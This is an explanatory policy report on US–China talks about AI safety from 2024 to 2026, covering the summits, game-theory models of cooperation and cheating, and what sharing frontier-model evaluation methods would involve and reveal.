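# US–China cooperation on AI safety: shared evaluation methods and misuse by non-state actors

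## How the two governments came to discuss AI risk, and what they have agreed

The United States and China build most of the world's strongest artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and each government treats a lead in the technology as a matter of national power. Their first official talks on the dangers AI poses to both countries took place in Geneva in May 2024, under President Joe Biden, and no second round followed for more than two years. In 2026 President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen, and their governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a line of communication for AI incidents. Almost all of this comes from statements that each government wrote alone, or from remarks by one American official, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

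The talks concern frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. These models can find flaws in software or plan laboratory procedures, and their developers cannot assume that every user means well. Developers therefore run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards hold. Safeguards are measures to prevent harmful use, such as refusals, filters, user checks and limits on access. Two governments could exchange their evaluation methodology, meaning how they design, run, score and interpret tests, without sharing the questions, the results or the model.

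Non-state actors are people or groups that do not act for a government, such as criminal gangs, terrorist networks and lone individuals. The term appears often in American accounts of the talks because it separates misuse that neither government would defend from the two governments' own military and intelligence uses of AI.

Diplomats also sort talks by who takes part. In Track I talks, officials speak for their governments. A Track II dialogue is a series of unofficial talks between experts from two countries, and Track 1.5 talks include both officials and experts. Experts in Track II and Track 1.5 talks can try out ideas that officials cannot yet voice, but only Track I talks produce commitments. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) describes a Track 1.5 meeting in Beijing in August 2026, where Chinese agencies and think tanks discussed AI and trade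 with American participants, including the Asia Society.

### Geneva, Lima and a two-year gap

Biden and Xi agreed to open government talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023, and delegations from the two governments met in Geneva the following May. The meeting dealt with military uses of AI, according to the Brookings analysis *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, but the delegations were poorly matched. Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led a group of American technical experts, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign-policy officials. A specialist who asks how the other side tests a model needs a counterpart who runs or supervises such tests, because a diplomat can only refer the question to colleagues at home.

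Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* attributes the difference between the two teams to their governments' purposes. China saw the AI dialogue as another way to steady its relationship with the United States, much as it had seen earlier climate talks, and its science, planning, internet and industry agencies took part in a supporting role. The US team, led by the National Security Council and the State Department, wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. Neither account shows that this mismatch alone ended the talks. Biden left office in January 2025 before a second round had taken place, which would have interrupted the talks even if the teams had been well matched.

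One result came in November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026), from a newsletter on Chinese AI policy, credits the Geneva round with producing it. The commitment does not address what AI may do in the early warning, targeting and communications that lead up to that decision, and it includes no means of verification. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, whose views the newsletter summarises, has called a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. He would build on the Lima commitment by bringing in other nuclear powers such as Russia, France and Britain, and by working out detailed rules for assessing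 and controlling the risk.

Trump and Xi agreed a trade truce in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025. But according to the newsletter, the two governments held no formal discussion of AI risk between the 2024 dialogue and the Beijing summit of May 2026. Chinese policy figures had begun calling for talks before the summit. At Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for the Track I dialogue to be revived. A month later, at the Munich Security Conference, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks.

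### Claude Mythos and the Beijing summit

In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave access only to selected organisations. Miami Herald's *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race* reports that Bessent, at an event in Washington, called the model a revolutionary step that would keep America ahead and dismissed a suggestion that China was catching up fast. Analysts at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an influential foreign-policy think tank in Beijing, instead saw Mythos as evidence that general-purpose AI was advancing quickly and that its risks had become a global problem, in an essay published on the first day of Trump's visit in May.

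Both readings give the two governments a reason to talk. If one company can build a system with these skills, others will follow, and some will guard their systems less carefully or publish them. In June the US government limited foreign access to Mythos, which made talks more important for another reason. Chinese officials could now be discussing the dangers of the strongest American models without Chinese experts being able to examine them. Brookings lists open-source models, export controls on chips and China's access to American models among the questions that the dialogue has to settle.

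Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. China's foreign ministry announced afterwards that the presidents had held a "constructive exchange" on AI and had agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue, but it gave no details of the scope. Bessent was more specific. Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, reported for Reuters that the two governments planned a shared protocol of best practices meant to stop "non-state bad actors" from misusing the strongest models. Bessent counted the talks on AI protocols among the three most important achievements of the visit. He also called it "of utmost importance" to stay ahead of China, and said Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because the US was in the lead.

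That protocol is therefore one official's account of the purpose of the talks. The Chinese announcement confirmed a dialogue but nothing about non-state actors. Before the summit, Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, had spoken of a "race to the top" on safety, which suggests a wider agenda than Bessent's. Chinese scholars publishing that week, who did not speak for the government, also went beyond Bessent's agenda. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought a sweeping framework unrealistic and proposed narrow items, including technical exchanges on evaluation. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University accepted an exchange of evaluation methods and incident reports if it ran both ways, but warned that China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the United States alone defined.

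Bessent expected the talks to start within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months. By then, trade negotiators had taken over the coordination from the diplomats and science officials who handled it in 2024. An analysis from Fudan University, published after the Beijing summit, attributed the change to the trade teams' frequent meetings and stable channel. It predicted a more pragmatic dialogue, with more emphasis on export controls and the governance of models. The arrangement solves one part of the Geneva problem, since the two teams know each other well. However, trade negotiators are no more likely than diplomats to know how to test a frontier model, and AI safety is now discussed alongside tariffs.

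### New York and Washington, September 2026

Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, reported for Reuters that Bessent would lead the first official bilateral talks devoted only to AI since Trump's return to office. The two sides met in New York on the weekend of 19 and 20 September. China's commerce ministry treated the session as part of the eighth round of economic and trade consultations. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), the ministry's spokesperson, He Yadong, said that the two sides had reached several points of consensus on tariffs, trade and investment. On AI he said only that they had held their first dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism". The two governments had already held AI talks in Geneva, outside that mechanism. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*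 (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, described the consultations as a whole as candid and constructive.

Xi visited the White House on 24 September. According to the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), Xi urged safeguards and Trump resisted curbs. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

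Late the next evening the US government published its version of the outcome, The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, quotes the passages on AI. The fact sheet has three elements:

- Both sides would refer to AI as "super intelligence" or "SI", Trump's preferred term.
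- They would create a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of the technology, with the next meeting by November.
- They would open a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents".

The summary in Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) lists the channel among many subjects, including tolls on international waterways, Iran's nuclear programme and North Korea. Berkowitz pointed out that nobody had said which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other.

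The Chinese government issued its own statement on 26 September, which matches the American one in substance but differs in vocabulary. According to a Reuters report relayed by Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026), the two sides agreed to discuss risks and benefits, hold the next round in November and set up a communication channel. The Chinese statement refers to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the new term, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) also noted, whereas Beijing said that it valued Washington's use of the term but did not adopt it.

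The difference in names could matter later, because researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems far more capable than people. An official who read "SI incidents" in that sense would exclude nearly everything that has gone wrong so far. Trump uses the word for the whole technology, so for now both names mean the same thing. Two days after its statement, China's government called the dialogue an "important pathway", according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

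American specialists quoted by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, expected modest results from the planned talks. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thought September's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. In his view, China has little reason to accept limits because it trails the United States but is close enough to believe it can catch up. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University said the realistic aim for November was to discuss how each country sees the risks and what it can do domestically to reduce them.

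### Shenzhen, November 2026

Bessent raised expectations on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said that the coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the SI Dialogue, and added: "We also expect to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" (Reuters, in The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He meant testing before release, and he named practices for keeping human judgment in command as a second subject. He described the incident channel as something the two sides had already agreed to. The exchange of testing practices is an American expectation with some support in China, since Xiao and Cai both proposed something similar in May, but no published Chinese statement from September or November commits the government to it.

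The APEC summit opened in Shenzhen on 18 November, two days after the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on remote access to advanced chips. Trump and Xi met on the 19th and agreed to draw up an action plan for "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", according to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which took its account from Xinhua. The Chinese foreign ministry also recorded Trump as calling for cooperation on "super intelligence", but its account describes no specific safety mechanism, as EconoTimes'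 *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) observed. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported a pledge of greater AI cooperation in the Chinese readout, but no major breakthrough.

The leaders signed one joint text that day, with President Vladimir Putin of Russia. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) has four points, on United Nations reform, petroleum, international courts and nuclear war. The three countries promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The declaration contains nothing on AI, although it was an opportunity to act on Sun's May proposal to bring Russia into the Lima understanding on human control of nuclear weapons. According to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem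 Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*, Putin said afterwards that all three leaders broadly agreed on the need to watch some uses of AI to prevent security threats.

Bessent made the most concrete claim about Shenzhen a day later, when he told CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (Reuters in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He first said that humans would take part in "any military decisions that SI makes", but a little later said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would apply even to a drone choosing its target, whereas the second would apply only to large operations, which few commanders would hand to a machine anyway.

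VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks contained the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. They have also yet to decide what counts as a major operation or how much human participation is enough. The new understanding covers far more military activity than the 2024 nuclear commitment made in Lima, but has much weaker standing because only the Lima commitment was put in writing by both governments. The evidence for the 2026 agreement is Bessent's account and a Chinese sentence about human control of AI in general, which is consistent with the agreement but does not mention armed forces.

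### Trump on global rules and "joint guardrails"

Trump's statements that week were mixed. At APEC he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, though he also called the technology "almost completely good" with "some bad elements" that need watching. After meeting Xi, he said that safety measures were positive, at least on a minimal basis. When a reporter asked what that meant, he replied that the two had not gone into definitions, iDNES.cz reported. On 20 November he told the White House press corps that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) gave no further details on what the guardrails would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. The station also mentioned a domestic reason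 for the change of tone: technology outages in the United States had grown serious enough for Trump to replace the White House cyber director.

Trump's two positions are compatible if he objects to the forum. He refuses rules from a world body, but a private arrangement between two presidents leaves him free to define it or drop it. In September, however, he had also resisted bilateral curbs for fear of losing the lead, and nothing he said in November explains what changed his mind. Xi wants international rules. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, he called for shared governance rules and technical standards, and one of Cai's conditions for cooperation was that AI governance must not become a closed club of a few powers. A bilateral guardrail could still suit China as a first step.

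The table sets the two governments' positions beside each other and gives the standing of each item.

| Subject | American side | Chinese side | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Biden, Lima, November 2024 | Xi, Lima, November 2024 | Affirmed in both governments' accounts |
| Keeping strong models from non-state actors | Bessent's "protocol", May 2026, in Lawder | Announced a dialogue, without scope | One official's account |
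| Regular dialogue on risks and benefits | "SI Dialogue", fact sheet of 25 September | "AI Dialogue", statement of 26 September | Agreed, in two separate texts |
| Incident channel | Fact sheet of 25 September | Included in what both sides agreed, in Reuters' report | Agreed, with no published threshold |
| Exchange of testing practices | Bessent, 10 November, in The Straits Times | No specific mechanism in the Shenzhen account | One official's expectation |
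| Humans in major military action | Bessent, 20 November, in The Straits Times | General call for human control of AI | One official's account, in no written statement |
| "Joint guardrails" | Trump, 20 November, in KJZZ | Call for communication and coordination | One president's announcement, without content |

### The November round and the Miami summit

The next round of the dialogue was due by November, and VOA had reported that it would probably take place around or during the APEC summit. News coverage up to the start of December does not make clear whether it did, and gives no date, list of participants or outcome for a separate round. Bessent sat beside Trump in the talks with Xi, so the leaders' meeting may have replaced it, or officials may have met in Shenzhen without announcing it. A first exchange about recent incidents might well stay private, so silence would not mean that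 the round had failed. But it would leave outsiders unable to tell whether technical staff attended this time, after the problem with their attendance in Geneva.

The next opportunity is the summit of the G20, the group of major economies, which the United States will host at Trump's golf resort in Doral, near Miami, on 14 and 15 December. In July, *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that Washington had stripped down the G20 agenda and saw the summit as a setting for the two presidents to meet. Trump has since told Fox News that Xi will come, according to a Russian report, AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). A Romanian report, *Trump spune că Putin a refuzat invitația* (2026), quotes him as saying only that China would send some representative. It lists the main themes as deregulation,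 energy security and new technologies. AI would fall under new technologies, though the United States has put deregulation first on the programme.

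## Which risks rivals have reason to manage together

In May, the first subject Bessent named was misuse by non-state actors, and specialists in both countries often propose starting there. A risk suits agreement between rivals when it meets four conditions. It must harm both sides, and neither side can gain from the other's harm. Carelessness on one side must also hurt the other, since otherwise each could deal with the risk alone. Finally, each side must be able to tell well enough whether the other is doing its part without inspecting its laboratories or learning its secrets.

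The risk that a terrorist group will use a model to make a biological weapon comes close to meeting all four conditions. Hass and Chan point out in *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?* that both countries are potential targets. Working against such groups requires neither broad trust nor a compromise on national interests. Carelessness in one country also endangers the other through safety arbitrage, in which an attacker picks the least restricted model available, wherever it comes from. McGuire doubts Beijing's good faith, but even he accepts in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that such a weapon could be catastrophic for both countries and that dealing with the risk will eventually require cooperation.

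Both governments have reason to cooperate against cybercriminals, who threaten hospitals and power grids in both countries, but each also wants to be able to break into the other's systems. Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) noted that both were testing frontier models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The US National Security Agency was trying out Mythos, and Anthropic had accused Beijing of using its Claude model to automate parts of an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. The Straits Times reported that in November Bessent called an American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

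In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) treats cyber risks, along with biological misuse, as a logical starting point. She suggests that the two governments identify protected categories of critical infrastructure and explore voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. If such a list covered the governments' own hackers as well as criminals, each government would have to give up activities it values and would have a reason to cheat.

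### When each side wants to act if the other does

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, shows why that reason to cheat matters so much. Suppose, for illustration, that adopting safeguards lowers a country's payoff by 1, and that an attack lowers each country's payoff by 6 unless both have safeguards, because attackers will turn to whichever country's models lack them. Each cell of the table gives the American payoff first and the Chinese payoff second.

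| | China adopts safeguards | China does not |
|---|---|---|
| **US adopts safeguards** | −1, −1 | −7, −6 |
| **US does not** | −6, −7 | −6, −6 |

If China has safeguards, the United States loses 1 by matching them and 6 by doing nothing, so it does better by matching them. If China has none, the United States does better without them, because adopting them adds 1 to its losses and prevents nothing. China faces the same choice. The outcome is stable if both countries adopt safeguards or if neither does, meaning that neither can do better by changing only its own choice. Both countries prefer the outcome with safeguards. This is an assurance game, in which each side prefers to cooperate if it is confident that the other will.

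Neither government needs much confidence that the other will act. Let *p* be the probability that the other country adopts safeguards. Adopting them costs 1 for certain, and the attack adds a loss of 6 if the other country fails to act, so the expected loss is 1 + 6(1 − *p*). Doing nothing leads to a loss of 6. Adopting safeguards is therefore better when *p* is above 1/6. In general, the threshold is the cost of the safeguards divided by the damage they prevent. Inexpensive measures against a very destructive attack make sense even for a suspicious government. But if safeguards cost 5 instead of 1, each government would need to think the other more than 83 per cent likely to act.

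Talks can give each side this confidence because neither has a motive to lie. A country without safeguards loses 6 whatever the other does, so it gains nothing by tricking its rival into adopting them. Each government needs to learn whether the other understands the danger and has the skill to guard against it.

The game assumes that safeguards in one country alone achieve nothing. In practice, some attackers would find no substitute model, or only a weaker one. If one country's safeguards cut the damage to both from 6 to 4, a country acting alone would lose 5 instead of 6. Each government should then adopt safeguards whatever the other does, and talks would help mainly by improving those safeguards.

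### When each side gains by cheating

Now suppose the two governments consider limiting something that benefits them, such as how fast they develop frontier models or let firms automate jobs. If both limit it, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one does, it gets 0 and its rival gets 5. If neither does, each gets 1.

| | China holds back | China presses ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
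| **US presses ahead** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 3 by holding back too and 5 by pressing ahead. If China presses ahead, the United States gets 0 by holding back and 1 by pressing ahead too. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by pressing ahead whatever the other does, so both press ahead and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back.

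Confidence that a rival will hold back does not remove the incentive to cheat, because that is when a government gains most by cheating. A government that plans to cheat also has every reason to promise restraint, since it gets 5 if its rival believes the promise and 1 if not. An agreement therefore has to change the payoffs. If the other side detects a breach with probability *d* and can impose a penalty *F*, cheating on a rival that holds back brings 5 − *dF* on average. This is less than the 3 from mutual restraint only when *dF* is greater than 2, so with a penalty of 4, detection has to be more likely than not. Verification raises *d* and enforcement raises *F*, and an agreement needs both to deter cheating.

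Repeated dealings can deter cheating without a formal penalty. If one breach ends cooperation for good, a government that cheats gains 2 in the first round and loses 2 in every later one. Restraint is then worthwhile for any government that values the next round at least half as much as the present one. If a breach stays hidden for a second round, the minimum weight on the next round rises from 0.5 to about 0.71. Slow detection therefore weakens even an agreement between patient governments. A government that expects cheating to bring a decisive lead may also give later rounds little weight.

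*AI Dialogue with China*, from the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, gives two examples of arms treaties that a party abandoned or broke. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleship tonnage, which the parties could count. By the time Japan withdrew in 1934 and began building without limits, the other navies had spent years planning around the treaty. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. The institute thinks an AI treaty would be at least as hard to verify, because counting a model's parameters does not show what it can do, and a research programme that complied would look the same as one that did not. It advises talking with China but signing nothing that limits American developers.

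### What the games leave out

Both games assume that each government cares only about its own payoff, but rivals also care about their relative position. This makes an agreement on safeguards harder to reach, and it weakens an agreement on restraint far more. Suppose that each government adds its lead over the other to its payoff, or subtracts its deficit. In the assurance game, mutual safeguards remain stable, but the confidence each side needs in the other rises from one in six to one in three. A country without safeguards now also gains a little when its rival pays for them, so it has a reason to lie. In the prisoner's dilemma, the payoff for cheating on a rival that holds back rises from 5 to 10, while the payoff for mutual restraint stays at 3.

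McGuire believes that Beijing thinks about AI largely in relative terms, and that its priorities come mainly from fear of falling further behind the United States, much less from the danger of non-state actors with strong models. He also expects Chinese officials to see any limit on China's AI capabilities as arms control, which leading Chinese military strategists have described as a "struggle" that great powers use to protect their advantages. Washington might therefore see a rule against releasing certain models as a safeguard worth having if both countries adopt it, while Beijing might see the same rule as a demand to weaken its position.

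Neither government acts as a single body. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both capitals, where the people who know most about testing models have little power and the agencies in charge lack the ability to test them. The main American testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has no control over releases and relies on voluntary arrangements with companies. In April 2026 the White House forced out CAISI's new head after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. In China the internet regulator, several ministries, the security services and the armed forces all have a stake, but no agency has a clear mandate to evaluate frontier risks. A president can therefore promise safeguards without having an agency that can define them or companies that must adopt them.

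American politicians disagree too, and not along party lines. After the Beijing summit, Semafor reported that the Republican senator James Lankford favoured a dialogue and the Democrat Andy Kim was open to one. Richard Blumenthal, also a Democrat, doubted that China was a trustworthy partner and thought talks would probably lead to theft of intellectual property. The Geneva channel did not survive the change of president, so Chinese officials have to judge whether an American promise will outlast the people who made it.

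### A small poll of former officials and AI safety specialists

Shortly before the September summit, Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat and a fellow at the research organisation GovAI, published a poll on which subjects could survive these pressures. Kimmel polled two groups, one of seven former US officials who had taken part in official US–China dialogues under Obama, Trump and Biden, and one of six people who work on AI safety or take part in Track II dialogues on it. Both groups rated twelve possible topics from 1 to 5 for feasibility (the chance that a government dialogue could make meaningful progress) and value (the topic's importance in reducing serious risks from advanced AI).

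Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable, but differed on whether it could work. The former officials thought it had a better than even chance on only two topics: nuclear risk, on which Biden and Xi had already reached an understanding, and the use of new models to find and repair flaws in open-source software. The Track II and AI safety group was more optimistic about nearly every topic and considered the topics more urgent.

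Four topics led when Kimmel combined feasibility and value:

- the risk that current or near-future models help people build chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- biosecurity controls on models
- risks specific to non-state actors
- nuclear risk

Kimmel attributes the strength of the first three to the fact that experts can discuss these threats technically and the two governments' interests generally align. That fits the assurance game. But the three overlap, since a terrorist who asks a model for help with a pathogen falls under all of them, so their success is closer to one result than to three. The officials' confidence in software repair is harder to fit to that model. Both countries depend on much of the same open-source code and would benefit from repairs, but their intelligence services can also use unrepaired flaws. Kimmel thinks this topic would require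 close cooperation.

Thirteen people are too few for a fine ranking. If one person changes a score from 1 to 5, the average moves by 0.57 in a group of seven and by 0.67 in a group of six. Kimmel found the officials through his professional contacts and the other group through contacts and referrals, and people who know one another may share assumptions. All seven officials were American, so their scores do not show what Chinese negotiators consider feasible. Kimmel also drew some topics from news coverage of the planned dialogue, which had already emphasized non-state actors. The gap between the two groups is the most believable finding, because it fits their experience. The former officials had watched talks collapse over unrelated crises, as when China suspended several dialogues after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022.

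### Exchange, parallel action, red lines or limits

People who agree on what the two countries should discuss still disagree about what form the talks should take. In their Brookings analysis, Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander want a regular exchange between technical experts in which neither side trades concessions. The exchange would cover cyberattacks, AI help with weapons, and reliability failures that could damage critical infrastructure. The two writers do not want the talks to aim for a treaty or even shared norms, and would discuss red lines only after a gradual process had restored some trust.

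They take the Lima statement on nuclear weapons as a model. Each government had its own reasons to keep humans in control of the decision to use them, and the two negotiated only when and where to say so. McGuire draws a more pessimistic conclusion, calling nuclear weapons "likely a class of one" because he sees no other military capability for which both governments would give up the advantages of AI. The understanding on major military operations that Bessent described in November would be a second example if the two governments ever put it in writing.

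In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace calls his approach "AI safety in parallel". Each government takes similar steps for its own reasons, without making them conditional on the other's. Sheehan expects domestic politics and national self-interest to drive the most important decisions. Talks would improve each side's methods and let each see what the other is doing. Without them, he argues, leaders will assume that the other side is sacrificing safety to win the race.

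Sheehan separates confidence from trust. An American official cannot take a Chinese official's word that Beijing is testing for a particular danger, but a long technical conversation often reveals whether the other side has thought seriously about the problem and worked on it. Sheehan concedes that this does not guarantee action. The assurance game does not require a guarantee, only an estimated chance of Chinese safeguards above the threshold of one in six. Raising the estimate from one in ten to one in four is therefore enough. In the prisoner's dilemma the same discovery changes nothing, and Sheehan admits that his approach may not be enough, depending on how the technology develops.

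Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, would go further. Brookings quotes him as saying the dialogue could set up a "crisis management mechanism" with red lines on AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, autonomous military escalation, model theft and use by non-state actors. MacCarthy and Schonander think this is too much for the next phase. The list also combines risks neither government wants, such as terrorists obtaining a pathogen, with acts that benefit the government committing them, such as stealing a model or breaking into a network. Obama and Xi had already agreed in 2015 that neither government would conduct or knowingly support cyber-theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. Kimmel calls that agreement short-lived and unenforceable, because neither side trusted the other to judge intent.

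McGuire is the main advocate of negotiated constraints, but he does not expect them soon. He thinks an effective agreement is impossible while China believes it can catch up and does not fear American retaliation for breaking it. He wants narrow safety talks alongside "maximum pressure", meaning export controls without loopholes, which he estimates could extend the American lead from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. He argues that China would then have a reason to accept limits that also placed modest constraints on American AI, and that the United States could use its lead to enforce the agreement and its stronger models to help detect violations.

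His disagreement with MacCarthy and Schonander is therefore mostly about later stages, since all three want the first talks to focus on safety and exclude export controls. McGuire also told a panel at the Council on Foreign Relations that dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and serve as a confidence-building measure, according to VOA. The timing of his plan is a weakness, because a China that is falling behind might concentrate on catching up and refuse to negotiate. In a comment on an Anthropic policy memo, quoted by Domino Theory, Triolo doubted that deeper safety talks would survive "sharper competitive denial". Xiao asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. The American restrictions of 16 November are a small test of that concern. Trump and Xi still met three days later and endorsed more communication on AI, but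 they published no safety mechanism, and it is unclear whether they would have done so without the restrictions.

China Books Review's *Before parity* proposes a trade. In exchange for Chinese restraint, the United States would let selected Chinese firms have their software tested with Mythos. Anthropic's engineers would run the tests, and use would be capped. This would give Beijing a concrete defensive benefit. Sheehan rejects bargaining over safety because he thinks a government that adopts safeguards as a half-hearted concession will not do the work properly, though his example is looser chip controls, not software testing. His objection is strong for testing and safeguards, which take skill and sustained effort. It is weaker for restraint, such as not releasing a particular model, because a reluctant government can do that as well as a willing one.

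### Whether Beijing would use the talks to stall

Some American critics object to the talks in any form. Kimmel reports their argument that China has an incentive to give up very little, and that long negotiations delay changes to a status quo that suits it. A government can also attend talks to look responsible or to hold off binding rules. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* records a related charge, that Beijing will use the talks as "performative cover" for complaints about export controls. McGuire recalls Chinese diplomats complaining about American chip controls at the Geneva round, which gives this charge some support. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, Julian Gewirtz, a former Biden administration official, remembers that Beijing was unenthusiastic at first about discussing AI safety but gradually saw no major downside. If China loses nothing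 by attending, its attendance is weak evidence of its intentions.

Kimmel calls the critics' points fair but does not think they make cooperation on safety hopeless. He would leave export controls to economic channels and accept that the two countries will never agree on censorship. That leaves risks that affect both countries, where Beijing would delay its own protection by stalling. He also notes that American officials may have their own reasons to talk without acting. The ChinaFile discussion adds that China has given AI safety higher priority since 2024, and that the Lima statement shows limited agreements are possible.

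How much harm stalling would do depends on what Washington postpones while it talks. Under parallel action, American safeguards and export controls go ahead, and a fruitless meeting wastes only a few days of officials' time. The danger is greater if Washington delays new controls to protect the dialogue, or slows its own developers in the hope of a Chinese promise. The Asia Society expects any working arrangement to take at least one to two years because neither government has the institutions for it, so slow progress would not prove bad faith. Kimmel's separation of safety from export controls will be hard to maintain because the September round took place inside the trade consultations, where the same negotiators handle both.

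## What sharing evaluation methods would involve, and what it could give away

The exchange of testing practices that Bessent said he expected in November could mean a common form for writing up results or Chinese engineers testing an American model. The parts of an evaluation differ in how much sharing them would help the other country make its models safer and in how much it would reveal. A government loses little by explaining how its testers recruit volunteers, but it could lose a good deal by handing over the instructions that get a model to do its best work on a weapons problem.

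### The parts of an evaluation

Suppose testers want to know whether a model could help a criminal break into a hospital's computers. They begin with a threat model, an account of who might misuse the model, how, and at which points its help would matter. They use this to write a task set, the problems the model will work on. They then try to draw out the model's full ability, a step called elicitation. A model that fails when a tester asks once in plain words may succeed with better instructions, more attempts, extra software or further training, and a determined criminal would try all of these.

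Testers also need a human baseline, which measures what people achieve without the model. Comparing this with what people achieve with the model gives the uplift, which is how much the model adds to a person's ability to do something harmful beyond what their other tools allow. Scoring rules turn the answers into numbers. A danger threshold is the score at which the developer or the government has to act, for instance by strengthening safeguards or delaying release. The result consists of the score and the testers' judgement of what it means.

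| Part | What the other side would gain in safety | What it could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Dangers that its own testers have missed | Which attacks a country fears most, and perhaps where its defences are weak |
| Task set | Ready-made problems for testing its own models | Specialist knowledge of weapons or networks, and material for training a model |
| Elicitation | Fewer dangerous models that pass as harmless | Ways to get more out of its own models |
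| Human baseline | A way to separate the model's help from what people can do anyway | Little, unless the volunteers are weapons specialists |
| Scoring | Scores that it can interpret and repeat | The correct answers, if the rules include them |
| Danger threshold | A reference point for its own release decisions | How much risk the other government accepts |
| Result | Early warning that models have reached a dangerous level | How capable an unreleased model is, and where its safeguards fail |

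Elicitation methods are the hardest part of an evaluation to decide whether to share. Suppose the danger threshold is success on 50 tasks out of 100. A team with weak methods gets a model to solve 30 and approves its release, although a more skilled team would have got the same model to solve 65. The weaker team needs the better methods more than anything else in the evaluation. But those methods also make the model better at the tasks, which is what a government seeking a cyberweapon would want.

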